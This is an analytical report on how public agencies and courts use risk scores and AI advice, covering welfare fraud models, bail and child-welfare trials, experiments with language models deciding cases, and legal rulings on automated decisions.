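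Critics conclude instead that good practice was not enough, and that the city could have known this sooner. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. The city dropped age and some other variables after hearing from the committee, but went ahead. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later described the committee's "valuable input" on the design and use of the model, although the committee had advised the city to stop. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month the city had planned to begin it, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

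Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to the method as well as the process. A developer who equalises errors between migrants and non-migrants may leave a bias against migrant women, and correcting that may leave a bias against migrant women in certain districts. The groups become smaller at each step, until they contain too few people to measure. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, quotes a researcher who found that formulas for making algorithms fairer do not always work as intended. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can really determine discrimination only after it has happened.

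The critics are right that careful design did not produce a fair model, but the pilot was meant to test whether it would. Their complaint about the councillors is harder to answer. An elected body could have debated which kind of error to equalise, or whether to score applicants at all, before the city had spent four years on the project. The favourable reading also credits the city for a fairly easy decision, because the model it gave up was neither fair nor useful. Giving up a biased model would have been more impressive if it had been saving the €2.4 million a year the city had hoped for.

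Stopping Smart Check did not make the process fair either. Applications went back to caseworkers, and the city's own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has repeatedly postponed it.

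A smaller fault is that the project's public record is partly out of date. The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists as advantages that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally. The city hoped for these advantages before the pilot, and a resident who read only the entry would not learn that the pilot contradicted them.

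### Sweden, France and Britain

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. The agency would not disclose how the model worked, so the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and its partners obtained data from the agency's supervisory inspectorate on more than 6,000 people investigated in 2017. The agency had picked some of them at random, which let the journalists estimate how common mistakes in claims were in each group and compare that with whom the model selected. In November 2024 they reported that the model was more likely to wrongly flag women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The agency replied that the system complied with Swedish law.

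In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for older versions of the model that the national family benefits fund, CNAF, used to score households. In these versions, a low income, unemployment and, for some recipients, a disability benefit raised the score. The code does not show how often the model was wrong. CNAF could have found that out from its own investigations, but it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. Campaigners have taken CNAF to court.

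Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to choose which claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to check for fraud. The department tested the model and found statistically significant differences in how it treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not test for race or sex. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law in 2024, but the department had blacked out the details of which groups fared worse. The department kept using the model, arguing that an official always makes the final decision about a payment.

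In these three countries, the agencies held all the data an auditor would need, and outsiders worked with whatever part they could get. The resulting audits are not a fair sample of welfare models, because journalists and campaigners look for systems they suspect, and an agency with an embarrassing model has good reason to refuse access. Amsterdam and Rotterdam are well documented partly because they were unusually willing to risk embarrassment.

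### From scores to decisions

The British department's argument identifies a real limit of these audits, but it does little to support the department's case. A score has no effect until someone acts on it. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 Dutch and 100 foreign applicants from equally large groups, and an auditor calls it fair. If officials then clear 50 of the Dutch applicants but only 20 of the foreign ones, 50 Dutch and 80 foreign applicants face a needless investigation. Officials could also correct for a biased model by checking flagged claims more carefully when they come from the group it wrongly flags more often. An official's involvement does not show that this happens. The department would have to count what its officials do with flagged claims from each group.

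Officials' decisions also shape the evidence that auditors use. ProPublica's error rates describe only people whom the county released for long enough to follow, since nobody can learn what jailed defendants would have done if released. Welfare records likewise depend on whom an agency chose to investigate. Random checks help because they show how common rule-breaking is among recipients generally. Rotterdam carried out such checks but also trained its model on anonymous tips and on sweeps of particular neighbourhoods.

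Few researchers have traced risk scores through to the decisions they inform. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found only limited evidence of how public-sector systems behave inside the organisations that use them. It examines five years of real decisions at a public employment agency for disparities at each stage of recruitment. An auditor doing the same for welfare fraud would need each applicant's score, what the caseworker did with it, the result of any investigation and the outcome of any appeal. Amsterdam's arrangement, in which outsiders write the tests and officials run them, could allow an audit to use all of these records without releasing any files.

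## Trials and field studies of officials who receive AI advice

Agencies often defend their use of risk scores by saying that an official makes the final decision. To test this defence, researchers need to know what officials decide in similar cases when they see no score, or a wrong one. A randomised trial in Wisconsin, a change in the law in Kentucky and a software fault in Pennsylvania have made such comparisons possible.

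### A randomised trial of bail decisions

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) or require a cash deposit. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated a Public Safety Assessment for every case. It rated the risk that the person would miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent crime, and recommended either a signature bond or cash bail. Staff gave the assessment to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose which defendants' assessments the judge saw.

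In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they describe as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. In 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, the judge required cash bail about a quarter of the time, with or without the score. But the rate moved in opposite directions depending on the recommendation, as can be calculated from the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). When the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge required cash bail in 15 per cent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11 per cent after seeing it. When the recommendation was cash bail, the corresponding figures were 43 and 52 per cent.

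So the judge took some notice of the score, but it is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then offends, and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Court records reveal only the first kind, a gap that also limited ProPublica's audit of COMPAS.

Randomisation avoids this problem. The case number determined each person's group, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, then fewer of them in that group are given cash bail. The table applies this reasoning to Imai and colleagues' figures for new crimes.

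| Per 1,000 cases | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

With the score, the judge missed 11 fewer risks and gave signature bonds to 7 more people who stayed out of trouble, which implies 7 fewer needless demands for cash. The improvement is just under 2 percentage points, but this simple calculation has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated outcomes and a more refined method, and also found no statistically significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. These results come from interim data and are consistent with a small benefit or a small harm.

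The score never decided a case alone in the trial, but the researchers could still estimate how well it would have done. Of the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score, the judge and the recommendation agreed in 659, so they were right or wrong together. In another 195, the judge gave a signature bond against a recommendation of cash, and court records show how those people behaved. In the remaining 89, the judge required cash against a recommendation of a signature bond, so how those people would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. Researchers can assume first that all 89 would have offended and then that none would have, and the truth must lie between the two results. They narrow the range by using the cases in which the judge did see the score.

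By this method, following the score automatically would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, especially on non-white arrestees, and would not clearly have missed fewer risks. For violent crime, the judge did better if an unnecessary demand for cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a missed risk. Below that weight, the data did not show which was better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, a language model from 2024. It too was harsher than the judge, and it made more mistakes overall. But the judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what a current model could do with the whole file.

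The trial covered a single county. The same judge decided cases with and without the score, so what the judge learned from seeing scores could have affected the decisions made without them. Imai and colleagues looked for such an effect and found no sign of it. They found tentative evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky, although the formula does not use sex. The sample included only 400 women, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

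### Bail reform in Kentucky

Kentucky's results seem to contradict Dane County's, because recommendations in Kentucky changed judges' decisions a great deal, at least at first. In June 2011 the state began requiring judges to consider a risk score and recommending that they not set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, and quotes Stevenson's explanation that "judges were going back to their prior ways".

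Stevenson and Doleac (2018) give a much smaller figure, a rise of 4 percentage points in the share of defendants released, compared with a possible 37. The earlier figure covers only people released without bail, so it rises when a judge waives bail for a man who would have paid it, even though the total number released stays the same.

Judges already had access to defendants' risk levels before the reform added advice on what to do. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the prediction. Defendants could score from 0 to 24, and according to the Minneapolis Fed, 14 was the lowest score that counted as high risk. Judges therefore received a recommendation against money bail for a defendant with 13 points but not for one with 14. Albright compared the difference in how such similar defendants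 were treated before and after June 2011. Some judges had probably ignored the risk levels until the law made them look, so Albright adjusted for that too. The recommendation alone still increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the state advised release. The best evidence comes from defendants with minor charges and no risk factors. Judges could see without a score that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient decisions in their cases rose by about 15 percentage points. In Elish's crumple zones, the nearest human takes the blame, whereas Kentucky's recommendation appears to have reduced the judge's share of it. That may be welcome if judges were jailing harmless people to protect themselves, but it also leaves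 nobody fully answerable for a bad release.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that scores that misrepresent risk can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them. Albright found that judges departed from lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

The results from the two places conflict less than they seem to. Kentucky's recommendations were more lenient than its judges had been, so following them made decisions more lenient. In Dane County, the recommendation was cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge required it in about 25 per cent, so following the recommendations more closely meant more lenient decisions for some people and harsher ones for others. When the recommendation was lenient, Dane County's judge also became more lenient, though by less than Kentucky's judges did.

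### Judges who overrule a score

*Judging Risk* reports that a federal court found judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from recommendations as much as 66 per cent of the time. This figure does not show whether the judges were right to depart from them.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared bail judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants as each judge did. The court assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. The records of lenient judges therefore helped the researchers estimate how the defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant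 information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events.

In Dane County, by contrast, the judge did better than the score. That judge may have been unusually good, but the different methods probably explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang held the release rate constant, so their algorithm could outperform judges only by better selecting whom to release. Dane County's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, and a harsher policy usually requires cash bail needlessly more often, even if it ranks people well. Officials could fix part of that problem by raising the score at which the formula recommends cash bail.

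Officials override some AI advice for reasons other than prediction. Stevenson and Doleac also studied Virginia, where judges receive risk scores when they sentence certain offenders. The judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no solid evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges remained lenient with young offenders, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts have long considered less blameworthy. A researcher who counts only reoffending would record that leniency as a mistake, although many judges would consider it just. The legislature could settle the matter by specifying how much weight judges should give to youth.

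### Child-welfare workers and a software fault

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-abuse hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that used government records about each family to produce a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the software marked the call for "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

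The county later discovered that some of the software's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen the wrong score for some families. No ethics board would let researchers give workers false scores in real abuse cases, so the fault provided a rare opportunity to study how workers respond to them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 calls from before and after the software's introduction.

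The workers used the scores but did not follow them blindly. Before the software arrived, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30 per cent of the others. The investigators who visited the families later judged that more than half of the cases with understated scores needed services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

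The hotline workers were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 66 per cent of the calls that the software marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. Below the top of the scale, they treated overstated scores much like correct ones. This is less encouraging for people in Ms Hart's position, who need an official to notice when the software has wrongly raised a suspicion. Hotline workers may reasonably prefer a needless visit to a missed case of abuse, but a benefits office cannot justify refusing an eligible tenant in the same way.

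De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could get independent information from the caller and the family's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The workers may not have realised that a score was wrong, and may just have given more weight to what the caller said. Workers hired after the software's introduction may not develop the same habits. Most of the errors were small, so the study cannot show what would happen if a system failed badly.

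The software did not noticeably widen racial gaps in Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast this with Kentucky, where Albright had earlier attributed a wider gap both to individual judges' overrides and to judges in whiter counties following the lenient advice more closely. Inequality could therefore grow after an agency adopts a score because some offices follow the advice more than others, even if each official treats everyone they deal with alike.

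### Experiments with Dutch civil servants

Field studies rarely show why an official followed a piece of advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested two possible reasons, automation bias and selective adherence, in experiments in the Netherlands. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Participants made a hypothetical decision after seeing a prediction and other evidence that gave them reason to doubt it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

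In experiments with 605 and 904 members of the public, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The group of 904 did show selective adherence, whether the advice came from a person or a machine. A further experiment with 1,345 civil servants found neither selective adherence nor a greater tendency to follow the algorithm. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal came to a head, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could fade, as the effect of Kentucky's reform did.

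The comparison with an expert also limits what these experiments show about automation bias. Someone who trusts a poor algorithm and a poor expert equally will show no special deference to machines, but will still make bad decisions. Another limitation is that the participants did not have a queue of real applicants waiting.

Working conditions may explain some of the disagreement between studies. De-Arteaga and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on software too much, while having to answer to others makes them rely on it less. The type of task matters too. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with a fact to discover, such as flying aircraft and diagnosing illness, and the opposite tendency, to ignore software, in forecasts of people's behaviour. Bail judges make such forecasts, whereas Mr Lowe has to find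 out who lives in a flat, with forty more files waiting, so studies of bail judges may make him look more independent of the software than he would be.

### Whether a duty of oversight makes matters worse

Green concludes from such studies that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that policies expect of them. He argues that the policies are therefore harmful as well as ineffective, because requiring a human reviewer gives an agency a false sense of security, and it may adopt software it would otherwise have rejected. When the software does harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the reviewer, much as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions did when it defended its fraud model.

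Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate and that its plan for human oversight works, and then submit both claims to public review.

The Pennsylvania study is the best evidence against Green's pessimism, since it found experienced officials correcting real errors in serious cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that agencies should design systems to help people find mistakes rather than remove them from the process. But this fits Green's remedy quite well, because Allegheny County could now present evidence that its workers catch many understated risks, and would have to admit that they are worse at catching false alarms.

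Another reply is that an unreliable reviewer can still be useful. A caseworker who catches only a third of wrongful refusals still helps the tenants in those cases. This is a sound argument for having the caseworker, as long as nobody treats the review as proof that the remaining refusals are correct. The argument is weaker if the reviewer also reverses correct decisions, as Huq feared, or if the agency relaxes its testing because a reviewer is there.

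Ms Hart's council could measure this cheaply. It could give Mr Lowe and his colleagues 200 closed files for which it already knows the right answer, with a wrong recommendation in 40 of them. If they corrected 30 of the 40 and left nearly all the others alone, the council could reasonably rely on their review, but if they corrected only five, their signatures would offer little protection against wrong recommendations. The staff would have to work at their usual pace, because anyone who knows that a test is under way will read more carefully.

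### Language models as judges

None of the officials in these field studies had a language model that could read the file and draft the decision. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a model decides a case on its own. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a model to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 American federal judges and a group of law students. Participants decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The materials varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which should not legally affect the result, and in whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction.

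OpenAI's GPT-4o decided more like the students than like the judges. It was much more likely to uphold the conviction when the earlier ruling supported it, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. With a sympathetic defendant and a ruling that supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges did so about 40 per cent of the time, a figure based on only about eight people. The judges were legally free not to follow the earlier ruling. GPT-4o used its own summaries of the longest documents because it could not process them in full.

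A later experiment used a more ordinary case and a stronger model. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute over a car accident that 61 federal judges had already decided. Under Nebraska law the injured passenger would receive $750,000 for pain and similar losses, but Kansas law capped this at $250,000. In each version of the case, the court had to apply either a fixed rule, which selected the law of the state where the accident happened, or a looser test, which Posner and Saran took to favor the law of the state where both people lived.

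GPT-5 chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while only 52 per cent of the judges did so. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time. The older GPT-4.1 was right only 50 per cent of the time, because it chose the state where the two people lived even when the rule pointed to the place of the accident. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they would probably do better in a real case.

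Some of the answers counted as errors may have been deliberate. The judges chose Kansas law, which caps damages, in 31 per cent of cases, although it was the expected answer in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. They also doubt that the looser test has only one right answer, since it lets a court weigh several connections with each state. Some judges counted as wrong may therefore have used discretion that the law gave them.

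This complicates the case for having judges oversee a model. If GPT-5 drafts a ruling that applies the cap and the judge changes it, a strict reader of the law will think the judge has replaced a lawful decision with an unlawful one, while someone who thinks courts should soften harsh rules will think the safeguard has worked. People who value legislatures' control over officials have a reason to prefer the model. But if every court used it, no judge would resist a bad rule, and legislators might hear less about the harm the rule does.

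The 200 runs also all tested one model, which is like having one judge decide the same case 200 times. A single model may misread a statute the same way in every courtroom, whereas 61 judges who misread it will probably do so in different ways, and an appeal court will see the disagreement.

These experiments also did not include arguments written to work especially well on a machine. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), one model writes the arguments for a party and another considers how an American, English or Irish court should decide. Such tests matter because lawyers could try hundreds of versions of an argument on a model before filing the best one, which they cannot do with a human judge.

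A court could adapt Dane County's design by giving judges a model's draft only in even-numbered cases. Senior judges could then assess a sample of rulings from both groups without knowing which ones began with a model's draft. The court would learn whether the drafts led to better rulings and how often judges signed a draft that contained a mistake. It would first have to decide whether a judge's refusal to apply a harsh cap counts as a mistake.

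## What courts and legislatures have required

An official may sign a software recommendation after checking it carefully or without checking it at all, and judges have had to decide how that difference matters in law. Most of the rulings below come from cases brought by people who had legal help and enough at stake to sue, so they show how courts reason about disputed systems, not how agencies usually behave. Legislatures have also begun to write general rules, partly to cover the many cases that never reach court.

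### When a computer's output counts as a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an officer entered some details into a template, and a computer sent Pintarich a letter that the officer had not read. The letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115, including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him that he still owed most of the interest.

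The judges held, two to one, that nobody had decided to waive the interest. The majority said a decision generally requires both a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had sent a letter, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

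Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought this view of decisions might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" because agencies already used software to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter resulted from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see it as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown a letter by claiming that its officer had meant something else. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

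The majority's test leaves it unclear whether a letter that no official has seen can convey a decision. If Ms Hart lived in Australia and software refused her claim overnight, nobody would have reached a conclusion about it, so the refusal might not be a decision. That could help her, because her claim would still be open, or harm her, because a court that reviews decisions might find nothing to review. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) treats the case as a sign that traditional doctrines may no longer fit. The majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue, and parliament can avoid the problem by legislating that a program's output counts as the agency's decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which advises Australian officials who commission legislation, says that a system needs express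 legislative authority to make an administrative decision.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), paid more attention to how an output affects people. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It claimed the rest was a trade secret and that its customers made the decisions.

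Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in protection that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

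This ruling comes close to recognising de facto delegation in law. If software recommends refusing 200 claims and Mr Lowe refuses 196 of them, Ms Hart could argue that the recommendation was the real decision. That would be much harder to argue if he had refused only 120. The CJEU did not set a threshold. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so a claimant would need similar evidence about officials. A council that runs the software itself could also argue that there is no gap between two organisations, because it both produces the recommendation and decides the claim.

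### What defendants and claimants may find out

Eric Loomis also could not learn how COMPAS had scored him, because the method was a trade secret. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included high scores on all three COMPAS risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

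In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. Loomis had argued that he could not check whether his scores were accurate. The court replied that he could verify the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history listed in his report, and that the sentencing judge had seen the same report. But verifying the answers would not show him whether the formula weighted them sensibly. For example, he could confirm that police had arrested him 12 times, but not how much the twelfth arrest had added to his score.

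He also objected that the scores took his sex into account. The justices thought this made the scores more accurate, and ProPublica's figures for women give that view some support.

The justices did restrict how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must include a written warning that the company keeps its weights secret, that the scores identify groups, not individuals, and that some studies raise concerns about how they treat minorities. The warning must also say that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that it was not developed for sentencing. In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric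 L. Loomis*, Roggensack stressed that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

These limits are difficult to apply. The score may not decide whether a man goes to prison, but it can influence whether a judge thinks he can live safely under supervision, and a judge who thinks he cannot will usually imprison him. The justices also accepted that the sentencing judge had given the scores "little or no weight", partly because he said he would have imposed the same sentence without them. He may have been right, but people cannot reliably tell what influenced them. A comparison like Dane County's would be better evidence of the scores' effect.

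A federal judge in Idaho looked much more closely at the software itself. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities were using a state programme that pays for care at home or in the community instead of an institution. Each year, an assessor recorded each person's needs and software converted them into a budget. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and made further adjustments. The state called its reasons for cutting people's budgets "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the claimants.

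According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the state also argued that merely calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property or entitle them to a hearing. SCHUFA similarly claimed that it only supplied a number. The federal appeals court disagreed with the state and found its notices inadequate because they did not explain why budgets had fallen.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho then considered the program's accuracy. Its builders had started with 3,512 records, but so many were wrong or incomplete that their statistical software could use only 733. One faulty record gave a participant's budget as $24 million. State staff estimated that the program set inadequate budgets for up to 10 or 15 per cent of participants. When staff were still able to reconsider the program's figures, 62 per cent of the budgets they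 reconsidered rose. People with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to ask for reconsideration, so that figure can't be taken as the program's error rate, which the state had never measured.

Judge Lynn Winmill applied the *Mathews* test, which Coglianese and Lehr expect to favour accurate software, but here it counted against a program whose accuracy nobody had established. Winmill held that the program's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their property and so violated due process, and told the state to plan improvements and regular tests with the claimants' lawyers. The state also had to write down the standard for appeals, give reasons when it rejected an appeal, and let people use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence, even though a publisher held the copyright.

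Nearly 39 per cent of the participants had no legal guardian or conservator. Winmill therefore required the state, before confirming a cut, to get a commitment from someone competent to help each person appeal. An explanation alone would have done little for participants who could not read the notice.

The Idaho and Wisconsin rulings conflict less than they appear to. In Wisconsin, the judge who sentenced Loomis could cite his criminal record and the seriousness of his crime as independent reasons for the sentence, whereas in Idaho the program's figure became the budget unless someone changed it.

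A similar dispute in Arkansas was decided on a narrower point, whether the state had given adequate public notice. In 2016 the state began using a formula to set how many hours of help disabled people received at home, which nurses had previously set. Seven people sued, alleging that the change had cut such care by an average of 43 per cent. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them, according to a summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018 a trial judge barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule. The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains on its website that the judge found its public notice had not described the nature and significance of the new method.

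The ruling therefore addressed the lack of public consultation that Citron had warned about ten years earlier, but did not establish a claimant's right to an explanation of the formula. An agency that gives proper notice can comply with such a ruling and still make the same cuts.

European courts have been more specific about what an explanation must contain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the credit agency must explain, in a way the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The agency could instead show how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. Under this approach, the council could tell Ms Hart that it would have paid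 her if the payroll record had not listed her son at her address.

The CJEU also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Loomis got no such review, and his judges had no more access to the formula than he did.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, set a stricter standard for public bodies in 2019. Teachers had complained that software assigned them to posts far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got posts closer to where they wanted to work. In April the Council of State held that the rule in the software is a legal rule even though it is written as code. The public must be able to learn who wrote it, what data it uses and how it ranks priorities, and judges must be able to review it fully. In December the court added that an official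 must be able to check and overrule the result, and that a firm that supplies software to the state accepts that others will see how it works. Under that principle, the council could not use a secret address rule in its contract as a defence against Ms Hart.

### When a whole system is unlawful

Ms Hart might want an end to scoring more than an explanation of her score. A coalition of Dutch civil society groups and a trade union asked for this when it challenged SyRI, a system that combined records from different government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

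The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to do it. But the state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, so neither residents nor the judges could check whether the system discriminated against poor people or migrants. The law also let the state combine a great deal of data, with too few safeguards to justify the intrusion. The state lost largely because it kept the model secret, and the ruling does not show how the court would have judged a published one.

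The government did not appeal, and the ruling ended SyRI. Other welfare scoring continued in the Netherlands because the ruling concerned a single piece of legislation. Rotterdam kept using its own model until the following year, and Amsterdam later tested Smart Check.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a general law that no agency had yet used, and allowed government bodies to base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm under strict conditions. The agency must tell people that it used an algorithm, and the algorithm may not process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. If someone appeals, the agency must decide again without relying on the algorithm alone. An agency that cannot explain how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret may not use it as the only basis for a decision.

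The agency must also control how the algorithm changes and be able to explain in detail to each person how it was applied to them. The Constitutional Council concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on a system that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. In effect, this excludes the kind of learning machine that Matthias thought nobody could be responsible for. A model that stays fixed between approved updates can meet the control requirement, but a complex one may still be too hard to explain.

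These conditions apply only to decisions that are based on the algorithm alone. CNAF's officials check the households its model selects, so the rule on self-learning systems would not by itself prevent the fund from using one.

### A judge who consulted ChatGPT

In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether an insurer could charge an autistic child fees for therapy. He confirmed an earlier ruling in the child's favour and included in his judgment several questions he had asked ChatGPT, along with its answers. One of them, whether such a child is exempt from the fees, was very close to the question before the court.

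In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT. It held that he had not violated due process, because he had reached his decision on legal grounds before he consulted the tool. But it warned that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, particularly in assessing evidence and deciding the case. Judges who use such tools must disclose it, check the answers and protect personal data. The court also ordered the judiciary's administrative body to issue guidelines, which it did that December.

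The Colombian judge disclosed that he had used ChatGPT, and the Constitutional Court could compare its answers with the rest of his reasoning. But a judge who used a chatbot first and wrote the reasons afterwards could produce a similar text. *Pintarich*, *Loomis* and the Colombian case all depended on whether a person had made up his own mind, and in each the best evidence was that person's own account. A court could get better evidence if its software recorded when a judge opened a draft and what the judge changed.

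### What the statutes require

Article 22 of the GDPR permits fully automated decisions with significant effects only when a contract makes them necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. This applies to decisions made by any technique, including a fixed rule. Governments mostly rely on authorising laws, and the CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that such a law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the decision.

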